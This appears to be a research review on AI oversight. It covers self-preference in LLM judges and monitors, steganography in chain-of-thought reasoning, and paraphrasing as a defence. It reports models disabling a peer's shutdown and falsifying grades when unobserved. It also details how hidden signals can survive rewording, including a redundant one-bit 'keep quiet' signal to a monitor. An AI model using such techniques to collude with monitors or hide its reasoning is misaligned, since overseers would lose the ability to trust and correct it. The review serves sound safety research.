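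All three models showed self-preference, a tendency to favour their own output when acting as judges, and it increased with their ability to recognise that output. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled with their own name, even when the label was false, but on the other set the labels made no clear difference. The study had no independent measure of quality, so some of the preference may have been deserved. The preference can't all have been deserved, because two models judging the same pair of summaries can't both have written the better one, yet their scores for their own summaries added up to more than 1.

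Later evidence points the other way. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten newer models write 2,000 short texts and asked each model who had written them. Given a list of the ten candidates, the models were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, about the same as chance. On the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7 percent of cases, although those families had written only 40 percent of the texts. When asked only "did you write this?", most models did worse than they would have by always answering no.

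Differences between the two tests probably explain some of this. Comparing two texts side by side is easier than judging one alone, and in 2024 GPT-4 already tended not to claim any single text, including its own. In the 2025 study, GPT-5 at one point leaned towards "no", reasoning that it was a bad idea to claim authorship without certainty. A yes/no question therefore also measures how readily a model claims authorship. Other results are mixed too. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites work by Ackerman and colleagues in which a small Llama 3 model recognised its own writing across several tasks, while *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Davidson and colleagues, who found that models just chose the answer they judged best.

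A model that is bad at recognizing its own copy would not reliably protect it on purpose. But this safeguard is fragile if 500 training examples are enough to teach the model to recognize its copy.

### Leniency towards the familiar

A model can favour text from its own family without recognising the text as its own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of freely downloadable models, none of which judged its own text. A family that writes well will earn high marks from every judge, so comparing how a judge treats its own family and the others would be misleading. They instead compared how different judges treated the same writer. Support for a family's answers was on average 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family, and all four families showed a gain.

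Much of this effect seems to come from familiarity. On average, a judge gave each word or word-piece of its own family's text about twice the probability it gave to those in other families' text. Controlling for this predictability shrank the estimated family effect by 61 percent, although the analysis cannot show that familiarity is the cause. Individual models also vary widely. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that some judges under-rated their own answers by as much as 38 percent and others over-rated theirs by as much as 90 percent.

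Using a monitor from another developer would avoid the family effect but would not solve the whole problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. The researchers also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

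Their measure extends an older one called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If a worker and its monitor are each right on 90 percent of questions and err independently, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 percent, and the monitor is also wrong on only 10 percent of the questions the worker gets wrong. If k is 0.5, they agree on 91 percent, and the monitor is also wrong on 55 percent of the questions the worker gets wrong. The monitor will not report a mistake that it makes too.

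### Rating an action after taking it

Khullar and colleagues asked ten models to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk, which is closer to approving a dangerous action than preferring a familiar summary is. Sometimes the model saw the action in a new conversation, presented as the user's submission. At other times the model had just produced the action itself and rated it in the same reply or the next one.

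In a fresh conversation, the model rated a randomly chosen working piece of code above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99 percent of the time. For code it had just written, the figure fell to 89 percent when it gave the rating in the same reply and 92 percent when it gave it in the next. In one setting, the model became five times more likely to approve insecure code that it had written after reading a planted malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked them itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

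Telling a model that it had written the code barely changed its ratings, and a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect. Moving the action into a new conversation largely removed the bias. Developers may not notice the bias because they often test monitors on prepared examples the monitors did not write, where it is much weaker or absent. A monitor could score 99 percent in such a test and 89 percent on its own work.

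Khullar and colleagues conclude that models can fail in ways that resemble collusion even when they have no plan to collude. A developer who finds that a monitor is lenient toward its own copy therefore has not proved that the two are colluding, and the monitor may be unreliable even if they are not.

### Sparing a peer

Some models do act to protect others. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a group led by Dawn Song at Berkeley told eight leading models about their past dealings with another AI and gave them a task that affected it. Nobody asked them to protect it, but all eight sometimes did, for example by introducing errors or disabling a shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models assigned to grade a peer pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, and falsified the scores when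 they thought nobody was.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, casts doubt on the idea that this behavior is loyalty among machines. It kept the same history but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the protection was no stronger for AI peers than for people. If the models are reluctant to harm anyone they know, a monitor from another developer might be just as lenient as a copy. In that case, it could help to keep the monitor from learning what will happen to the model it reports.

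## Hidden meaning in what models write, 2017 to 2026

Two copies of a model can share a private signal only if something has produced one. In 2017, researchers found that ordinary training had accidentally produced such a signal between two networks that converted pictures.

CycleGAN turns images of one kind into images of another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network drew a map from a photograph, and a second drew a photograph from a map. In training, each generated picture had to look realistic to another network that acted as a judge, and a photograph turned into a map and back had to match the original.

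The photographs reconstructed from the maps were nearly identical to the originals. This should have been impossible, because a map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so one map fits a vast number of photographs. In one case a pattern of black dots on a white roof was reproduced perfectly, although the map showed the roof as solid grey. When the researchers turned up the contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas of the map that had looked blank.

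The researchers tested the pattern by adding noise to the maps. Random changes of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small to see, did nearly as much damage to the reconstruction as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother changes, spread over larger areas, did little harm, so the second network was making little use of the roads and buildings a person would see. The researchers could also make it produce a photograph of their choice by adding an invisible pattern to almost any map. The pattern needed for this became fainter as training went on, which means the second network was becoming more sensitive to the kind of signal the first one produced.

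A picture can hide a lot of data. An image of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 196,608 numbers. If each number can stay the same or rise by one level without anyone noticing, the image can carry 196,608 hidden bits. A letter with fifty places where any of four wordings would do can carry 100 bits, so the image holds nearly 2,000 times as much.

Chu and Zhmoginov presented the result at a workshop called "Machine Deception", but neither network modeled an observer to deceive. Clark (2017) more accurately called it "accidental steganography" in *Generative steganography, automated data fuzzing with imgaug*.

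### Spare capacity

The accident required three conditions: a later step earned a reward that depended on information from an earlier step, the output between them had no proper place for that information, and the output contained detail that the judge did not check. Training keeps whatever raises the score, so the information ended up in the unchecked detail.

This also suggests a remedy, which is to give the network a place to store the extra details openly. In 2017, Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map for this purpose, alongside its three colour channels. *StegoGAN* (2024) later made use of the flaw by making the network separate the details that have a counterpart in the other kind of image from those that don't. Chu and colleagues also warned more broadly about any training objective that feeds one network's output into another, because the two networks can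 come to rely on features that nobody intended.

A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as working before its answer, fits this description closely. The model uses its earlier text as input, and training often rewards only the final answer. In 2022, a researcher posting as A Ray argued in *steganography in chain of thought reasoning* that hidden information could therefore accumulate there too. A long piece of reasoning contains many choices between phrasings that mean about the same, such as "I'm hungry" and "My stomach is grumbling". At first the model makes these choices more or less at random. Some will happen to correlate with right answers, and training on the successful attempts will reinforce them, even if the model has no information that anyone reads its reasoning.

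Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original way of writing, and Ray expected this to push the signal into the wording, where it would be least visible. One commenter objected that the penalty applies to every departure, including a new preference between two phrases that the original model used equally often. Both have a point. If the original model chose each phrase half the time, and the new one always uses the first for yes and the second for no, each use adds log₂(2) = 1 bit of penalty. A phrase that the original used 1 percent of the time would add log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Hiding a signal always adds some penalty, but the penalty is smallest where the original model was undecided. If yes and no are equally common, a reader who doesn't know the answers still sees each phrase half the time, so the signal scores zero on Cachin's measure of detectability.

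Another commenter asked why a model that knows something useful would not just write it down. This is the best objection to the 2022 argument, because plain language is the easiest way to pass on information and training normally rewards using it. A model would learn to hide information only if something kept it from writing that information openly. In the CycleGAN example, that was the judge, which would have rejected a map that showed black dots on a roof.

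### The loan summaries

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind set up a version of this with text. A language model read a loan application and wrote a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70 percent of the time.

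After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The model's performance dropped sharply, so nationality was driving its decisions. The information had passed through the tone of the summaries, which described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English teacher with the same figures as having "very little disposable income".

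The model conveyed nationality through tone even when it was not penalized for mentioning it openly. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely tried doing so. This partly answers the commenter of 2022, because the obstacle can be a habit from earlier training that nobody thought of as a constraint. *MONA*'s remedy was to stop rewarding the summary for the decision that followed from it. A model trained this way made decisions about as good as the permitted information allowed, and changing the nationality no longer affected them.

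Models can also pass information to each other in text that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes became fond of cats too. The paper disputes how general the effect is, and its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Even if the paper is right, the effect could still matter in practice, because developers often use methods like LoRA.

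### Four things that look alike

People use "hidden reasoning" for at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

*Unfaithful reasoning* does not reflect the real cause of the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning when the model has its answer before the working, or early in it, and then argues for that answer. A man does the same if he books a holiday cottage because his sister liked it, then writes a page comparing prices and views to justify the choice. The paper distinguishes this from internalised reasoning, in which the model uses the computation it performs while writing but does not express it in the words, which may have nothing to do with the problem.

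A *hidden message* conceals something the writer already knows. For example, a couple might agree before a party that "shall I open a window?" will mean "let's go home". The question sounds normal to the other guests, and whoever asks it already knows they want to leave.

*Encoded reasoning* is the steps a model actually uses to reach an answer, written in a form that readers can't follow. It may be obvious that the text contains something unreadable. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that GPT-5 used the word "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear purpose. This may be an early sign of encoded reasoning, but it could equally be a meaningless habit.

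*Steganographic reasoning* is encoded reasoning that also reads as ordinary text about something else. For example, a card player could keep score in a letter about her garden by making the number of flowers she mentions in each sentence the running total. She would have to look back at the last sentence to work out the next total, but her reader would see only a letter about flowers.

| | Do the words carry the working? | Does the text look ordinary? |
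|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful reasoning | No | Yes |
| Hidden message | No, the writer already knows the content | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning without disguise | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes |

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf et al., 2025) reports that models penalised for using certain words in their reasoning can learn substitutes for them while behaving as before. By the definitions here, that is encoded reasoning rather than steganography, because the text isn't disguised as being about something else. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) classes the loan summaries as dog-whistling, since anyone can read their tone.

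The fourth kind, steganographic reasoning, matters most for oversight because it completely defeats an argument that safety researchers would like to make. The argument is that if a task requires long written reasoning, and that reasoning shows no sign of a harmful plan, the model probably has no such plan. Unfaithful reasoning weakens this argument only somewhat, since a model that needs to write out a plan still has to write it somewhere. Readers can at least notice encoded reasoning when it is undisguised. With steganographic reasoning, the model writes out the plan in text that looks harmless.

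The argument also fails if the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks with no chain of thought. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor too, but described its reasoning as still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

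Several ordinary features of training can make a model's reasoning less readable, even when the developer doesn't intend this and the model isn't trying to hide its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to the suspected causes, which already included penalties from a monitor and accidentally letting the grader see the reasoning. Because the same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, habits that training instils in one can also spread to the other.

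### How far models can reason in disguise

Karpov split steganographic reasoning into two skills, computing a hidden result and fitting it into innocent text. Some models were good at the second when they already had the content to hide. Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single digits without a mistake, and a monitor noticed about one in a hundred of its single-digit messages. The model did worse with longer sequences and larger numbers. Averaged over number sizes, its accuracy per number fell from 79 percent for sequences of eight to 12 percent for sequences of fifty.

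In Karpov's tests, models rarely managed to reason usefully while hiding the reasoning from a monitor. Karpov gave five models puzzles that they could usually solve with open working but not without it, and asked them to do the working inside an answer to an unrelated question. To count as a success, a model had to get the puzzle right without alerting the monitor, on a problem where it failed both when it answered at once and when it wrote 400 full stops first. The full stops controlled for the benefit of extra computation alone. Across 18 combinations of model and puzzle type, the success rate never exceeded 11 percent and was mostly zero. The full stops generally worked better than the disguised reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with exactly one of these two methods, and it was the full stops every time.

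Those models had only instructions, so the result doesn't show whether training could teach them the skill. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (September 2026) compared how easily models learn to hide a message, to reason in an undisguised code, and to reason in disguise. They tried to teach each skill in three ways: examples in the prompt, rewards, and training on finished examples.

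Models learned the first two skills readily by all three methods. On most tasks, they learned disguised reasoning only from finished examples. Even then, learning it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as learning to hide a message, and several combinations of model and task never succeeded within the researchers' budget. When models were trained with rewards to disguise their running results in an ordinary cover text, they reached only 69 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

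The failing models got the first one or two hidden values right and then did about as well as chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that these models were working out the first few steps internally and writing down the results, which amounts to hiding a message. The card player in the example would be remembering her first few scores without looking back at the letter. To test whether the successful models used their text, the researchers changed one hidden value and let the model continue. Beyond the first few values, no successful model recovered the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward and the rest lost track of the sequence, which is good evidence that they depended on what they had written.

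The researchers guess that models struggle to combine these two easy skills because too much has to happen in a single step. The model must read back the last hidden value, compute the next, encode it and write a sensible sentence about something else. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation, but it fits the one important exception. When the cover task consisted mostly of arbitrary choices, so that the ordinary sentence took almost no effort, models learned disguised reasoning by all three methods. With only examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5 solved the hidden problem 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent without any working, although the eight other models failed. In one training run, a large model learned to use a disguise it had been shown, even though the researchers rewarded only the final answer.

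That exception comes up in ordinary programming. An agent that writes software often makes arbitrary choices, such as what to name a variable, and Schulz and colleagues think monitors should pay particular attention to these choices.

They give three possible reasons why nobody has seen steganographic reasoning in a publicly released model. Training may put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may have little control over what they write in it, or steganographic reasoning may be hard to do. The second reason is getting weaker. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought substantially better than its predecessors, though this doesn't mean that it does so in practice.

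The third reason may not last either. The researchers made learning artificially easy by using simple hidden problems and detailed feedback, so a model's failure to learn under those conditions is fairly reassuring. But they had the resources to train only small and medium-sized models with rewards, and they tested the strongest models only with prompts. In each setting, the more capable model was the one that learned. Karpov also found that the ability to hide known digits rose from one Claude Opus version to the next. The studies therefore support monitoring models' reasoning as a safeguard for models like those tested, and developers would have to repeat the studies for each new generation.

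### Defining hidden content by who can use it

In all these experiments, the researchers had the advantage of knowing what the hidden content was supposed to be. An overseer of a model in ordinary use has only the model's written reasoning and a suspicion that it hides something.

Cachin's measure requires a good description of innocent text. Getting one for a model's reasoning is circular, because the overseer must already know which reasoning is innocent to collect a sample of it. Using a sample from another model doesn't help much, because normal reasoning varies a great deal between models. Odd-looking text is also a poor sign of hidden content, since it may be a harmless by-product of training, and well-hidden content doesn't look odd.

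*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people hide information in order to use it. Simmons's prisoners, for example, would eventually have had to act on their plan to escape. If a text contains hidden content, a reader who can decode it should make better decisions than one who can't.

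The definition involves two readers. The Receiver may be able to decode the text. When the text is a chain of thought, the Receiver is the model that wrote it. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any private code. The overseer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a task with known answers and a way to score them. The task should be one that the hidden content would help with.
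2. Have each reader attempt the task without the text, and record the score U(without).
3. Have each reader attempt it with the text, answering at once so that neither can do fresh working, and record U(with).
4. Calculate how much the text helped each reader: I = U(with) − U(without).
5. Subtract the Sentinel's gain from the Receiver's.

The result is the steganographic gap:

Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel)

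A text is steganographic for this task and this Sentinel if the gap is positive. Formally, each U is the best score a reader of that kind could achieve, which the overseer has to estimate in practice. Dividing the gap by I(Receiver) gives the share of the useful information that the Sentinel cannot extract.

Suppose the task is a set of 100 questions:

| Reader | Right without the text | Right with the text | Gain |
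|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Sentinel | 35 | 50 | 15 |

The gap is 50 − 15 = 35 points, and 35/50 = 0.7, so the Sentinel cannot use 70 percent of what makes the text useful to the Receiver. If the model had written the same reasoning plainly and the Sentinel's score had risen from 35 to 85, the Sentinel would also have gained 50 points and the gap would be zero, even though it would still score lower than the Receiver. Subtracting each model's score without the text keeps a general difference in ability from being mistaken for hidden meaning, at least in simple cases. With only 100 questions, luck alone could easily move the gap by about 9 points, so a gap of 5 would not be evidence of hidden meaning.

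The method compares two readers of the *same* text, so the overseer doesn't need to define what innocent text looks like. It can therefore detect even a message that is perfectly secure by Cachin's standard, because the Receiver still answers better after reading it. The gap between the two readers depends on how useful the hidden information is, not on how many bits it takes. One hidden bit signaling a monitor to keep quiet could produce a large gap if the task is to predict what the monitor ought to do.

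Anwar and colleagues tried this on models that they had trained to track coin flips using private words for heads and tails. A Sentinel that had learned none of the words missed 92 percent of the useful information, while one that had learned half of them missed 29 percent. Letting a Sentinel reason about the text for longer also narrowed the gap, as expected if it was working out the code.

They also repeated the loan experiment. Their model reached about 90 percent accuracy, well above the 70 percent that honest use of the applicants' finances would give. But the Sentinel could predict the decisions from the summaries just as well as the trained model could, at about 88 percent, and it gained more from reading them. There was no positive gap, so by this definition the summaries were not steganographic, although *MONA* had called them that. The disagreement is partly about the stage of training,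 because Farquhar and colleagues found that with much more training their model moved from an openly readable tone to a signal that an untrained copy could not fully use.

The definition doesn't require innocent text, but it depends on choosing the right task and the right Sentinel. An overseer who tests whether some reasoning helps with a maths problem won't discover that it also contains a password. A positive gap may only mean that the Sentinel is less capable than the Receiver, which the overseer can check by trying several Sentinels. The test also misses content that the Receiver won't use until later. The Receiver could also close the gap by deliberately doing badly on the task, but to do this convincingly it would have to match the Sentinel's gain, which is difficult if it doesn't know which Sentinel the overseer is using.

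A copy of a model makes a poor Sentinel for that model because it shares any private convention the model has, and so belongs on the Receiver's side of the comparison. If an overseer asks the copy whether a text hides anything from it, the copy may truthfully say no. When Anwar and colleagues used the same trained model as both Sentinel and Receiver, the gap was about zero even though the text was full of code words. They saw a weaker form of this problem with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained to write in cipher. The gap was smaller when the Sentinel was based on ordinary GPT-4.1 than when it was based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models from one family can partly read one another's codes.

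## Paraphrasing to destroy hidden signals, 2023 to 2026

An overseer who can't tell whether a text hides a signal can still try to destroy one by paraphrasing. A second model rewords the text to keep its plain meaning and remove any signal hidden in the wording. Wartime censors did this to telegrams by hand, and language models can now do it to every message.

When one copy of a model reviews another's work, overseers can paraphrase the worker's report before the reviewer sees it, in case the original contains an agreed signal to keep quiet. They can also paraphrase each passage of a model's written reasoning before the model reads it back, so that the model has to continue from the passage's plain meaning.

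### How many bits survive

Suppose a text has 100 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "large" or "big", and an innocent writer uses each half the time. A writer who hides a message in these choices can send 100 bits. A paraphraser then goes through the text and flips each choice to the other wording with probability e, independently of the rest. The most that each choice can now carry is

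1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H is the binary entropy, which here measures how uncertain the intended reader is about whether the paraphraser flipped a particular choice. It is zero if the reader can be sure and one bit if a flip is as likely as not.

| Chance of a flip, e | Bits per choice | Bits in 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 53 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 19 |
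| 0.4 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 53 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |

At e = 0.1, the paraphraser flips only about ten choices, but the message loses 47 bits because the reader doesn't know which ten. There are roughly 2⁴⁷ likely patterns of flips, so the sender has to use 47 bits for redundancy to let the reader work out which pattern occurred. At e = 0.5, the wording is as random as a series of coin tosses and carries no information about the message.

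The capacity rises again when the probability of a swap exceeds 0.5. A paraphraser that always swapped "large" and "big" would leave all 100 bits in place, because the reader could swap them back. To destroy the signal, the paraphraser has to pick one of the two words at random with equal probability each time, or always write the same word.

The formula also assumes that every choice is equally likely to change. Suppose a paraphraser decides 80 of the 100 choices by coin toss and leaves the other 20 alone. If nobody can predict which 20, each choice has a 0.4 chance of flipping and about 3 bits survive. If the sender can predict them, perhaps because the paraphraser never changes numbers, those 20 choices alone carry 20 bits, even though the text may look thoroughly rewritten.

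A limit of 3 bits would cripple a hidden chain of reasoning, which has to carry many intermediate results, but it still allows a request to keep quiet, which needs only one bit. If the sender repeats that bit at 99 choices and the reader goes by the majority, the reader gets it right about 98 percent of the time even at e = 0.4. A second, independent rewording helps a lot. Two passes at 0.4 flip each choice with a combined probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which leaves about 0.1 bits in 100 choices and lowers the majority reader's accuracy to about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

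### What rewording costs

A paraphraser has to remove hidden signals while preserving the text's plain meaning. Replacing each report with the word "done" would remove every hidden bit, but also the information the reviewer needs. In a chain of thought, the model also builds on the reworded text, so one altered number can make everything after it wrong. If each rewording had a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious error, a chain reworded fifty times would have about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one.

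Paraphrasing also raises the same dilemma as the 2012 interpreter AI, since a capable paraphraser may preserve the hidden signal and a weak one may misunderstand the text. But restating an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so a weaker model might be able to restate an argument it couldn't have produced.

Roger and Greenblatt tested this at Redwood Research in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023). They first showed that encoded reasoning was possible in principle. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political answers that matched a user's views, given only the user's birth year and opinion of a president elected when the user was a certain age. Without writing out any intermediate reasoning, the model matched the user 54 percent of the time. After it learned to encode the election in its choice among 18 bland opening sentences, it matched 80 percent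 of the time. Randomly chosen opening sentences gave no benefit, so the model was using the information in the choice.

The researchers had designed that code and taught it to the model, so the demonstration doesn't show that models invent such codes. In two of six training runs, the model failed to learn the code properly. Roger and Greenblatt cited earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who found that models of the time did not depend on their exact phrasing to solve maths and logic problems.

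### The measured limit

Models that can barely hide anything make poor opponents for testing a defence. Roger and Greenblatt therefore wrote their own programs for hiding messages, which could call on language models as often as they needed. They expected these programs to be better at it than the models of 2023 would be unaided. Each trial had four steps:

1. A program has a language model answer a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer.
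2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which in most of the trials is weaker than the model that wrote the answer, rewords it.
3. Another program, which knows the hiding method, tries to recover the bits from the reworded answer.
4. GPT-4 compares the answer with a reference answer, before and after rewording, to check whether the hiding or the rewording made it worse.

To turn the results into bits, they assumed that a message of n bits either arrives intact, which happens a fraction f of the time, or arrives completely scrambled. The capacity is then

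C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For a one-bit message, the formula reduces to 1 − H(e), where e = 1 − f. A 30-bit message that arrives intact 5 percent of the time gives a capacity of about 1.2 bits. The formula underestimates capacity when part of a message gets through, but two other approximations gave similar results.

The trials used 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions. Some of the programs hid several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After rewording, almost all of them got fewer than 2 bits per answer through, and the few that did best had also damaged the answers most. Roger and Greenblatt put the limit at about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly a third of a page). This limit applies when the paraphraser also sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it, and when the overseer penalises answers that look abnormal.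 At that rate, Millen's 512-bit key would take nearly 60 pages.

The penalty matters because a paraphraser misses some hidden messages. Roger and Greenblatt considered a case where the paraphraser and the intended reader each detect an n-bit message with probability q, independently. The message gets through when the reader detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, so about n × q × (1 − q) bits get through per answer. With 30 bits and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits, even though the paraphraser catches nine messages in ten. Checking for suspicious answers ruled out the most blatant methods, but a method designed with the check in mind still got an average of 2 bits per answer through, with a small loss of quality.

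Rewording barely affected the maths answers. On the general instructions, it lowered the scores of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 8 percent. Roger and Greenblatt expected worse results where the exact words matter, as in poetry. They also checked that the paraphraser wasn't solving the maths problems itself. When GPT-3.5 reworded GPT-4's working, the reworded version kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. It also did better than new working that GPT-3.5 wrote to go with GPT-4's final answer. So for these problems, at least, a weaker model could pass on reasoning that it could not have produced. The 2012 objection to interpreters had made this seem unlikely.

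In October 2023, adding GPT-3.5 as a paraphraser raised the price of a GPT-4 answer by only about 5 percent, but it raised the waiting time by about 50 percent because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4. The delay is a more serious problem for an agent that has to wait for each passage before it can write the next.

Weaker paraphrasers fail in two ways. Some realise that a choice, such as a large prime number in an encryption program, could hold a message, but can't find a replacement. Others can't tell whether a change is safe. Swapping two steps in a program might remove a hidden bit or break the program, and only someone who understands the whole program can tell which. Roger and Greenblatt suggested having an evaluator penalise unusual choices, so that the writer takes its primes from a common library and follows strict rules about the order of steps. This applies the "always write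 the same word" remedy to programming, where Schulz and colleagues later warned that arbitrary choices give models the most room for disguised reasoning.

Roger and Greenblatt's limit could be too high or too low for real models. Their programs could rely on long calculations and a scheme agreed in advance, which a model might not have. But a more advanced model, after long training, might find irregularities in language that no human designer knows about. Paraphrasing also needs a paraphraser that can't use hidden messages itself. If the best such models that overseers can trust are much less capable than the models doing the work, the loss from paraphrasing will be much more than 8 percent.

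### The paraphrase-and-distil test

Paraphrasing can also reveal whether a model relies on hidden signals. If a model solves problems less well when it has to use reworded reasoning, something in the original wording may have been helping it. The obvious test is to reword the reasoning while the model is writing it, but an unfamiliar style can worsen performance even in a model that uses no hidden signals. In one exploratory trial, telling a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7 percent.

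Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, avoided this difficulty by training models on the reworded text. The test starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that teaches it to reason at length. Training it to imitate another model's writing is called distillation. The steps were:

1. Collect 10,000 pieces of reasoning in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a maths problem correctly.
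2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword all of them.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original reasoning.
4. Train a second copy on the reworded reasoning.
5. Give both copies problems from MATH, a standard collection, and let each write its own reasoning from beginning to end.
6. Compare how often they are right.

If the original wording contained a useful code and the rewording destroyed it, the second copy has no code to learn and should do worse. If the copies do equally well, the plain meaning was enough, but this conclusion holds only if the first copy performs about as well as the model it imitates. If it doesn't, both copies may have failed to learn the code. Roger found that the first copy came close to the original model. A gap between the copies is harder to interpret, because the reworded text may just be harder to imitate.

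The two copies' accuracy differed by only about 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,500 answers from each. Base models weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scored much lower overall, but again it made little difference which version of the reasoning they had learned from. The results were slightly worse when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded the reasoning in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent.

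Two more comparisons, on one of the weaker base models, tested whether written reasoning was needed. Roger trained one copy to answer with no reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 first, which gave it more room to compute but nothing useful to read back. Both did badly. He also tried deleting words at random, which was less informative. Removing 5 percent lowered accuracy slightly and removing 20 percent lowered it a lot, but the drop was about the same for original and reworded text. That could mean that the model relied on a fragile code, or only that broken sentences are hard to learn from.

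By February 2026, developers were checking for encoded reasoning before releasing a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports its tests of the model, has a section on ruling out encoded content in "extended thinking", the reasoning the model writes before answering. This section appears beside tests of the model's capacity for sabotage and of whether it deliberately does badly on dangerous tasks. In a separate report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic argues that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that lead to catastrophe, and describes the model's capacity for opaque reasoning as limited.

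### Signals that rewording leaves in place

Readers of the 2025 study pointed out that equal scores could mean either that the model used no code or that the rewording failed to remove it. Suppose a model always writes an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one. The second copy can learn to write equations after bulleted lists, which preserves the link. This is the e = 1 case in the table, where the paraphraser changes the entire signal without destroying any information.

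Roger replied that the paraphraser chose its words partly at random and had visibly made the texts more uniform, both of which break such links. He would have been very surprised if it had broken fewer than a fifth of them. If it broke at least a fifth, encoded reasoning would contribute at most five times the measured gap, or about 7 percentage points, whereas written reasoning as a whole improved accuracy by more than 50. He called this a rough sketch, since a small part of the reasoning might account for most of the benefit. The limit also grows with the gap, so a gap of 5 points in a future model would allow a hidden contribution of up to 25, which Roger said he would find very concerning.

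Another reader worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share a code with its successor and preserve it unnoticed. Roger thought this unlikely but agreed that other paraphrasers would be better. He had tried a smaller model but found it very hard to get it to reword long texts. The same reader doubted that maths problems give a model any reason to hide its reasoning unless training also penalises length. Roger replied that some people had expected a lot of hidden reasoning even under mild pressure to be brief, because English stores information inefficiently, and that his results mostly ruled this out. However, he had let the model write at length, so his results are weaker evidence about models under strong pressure to be brief.

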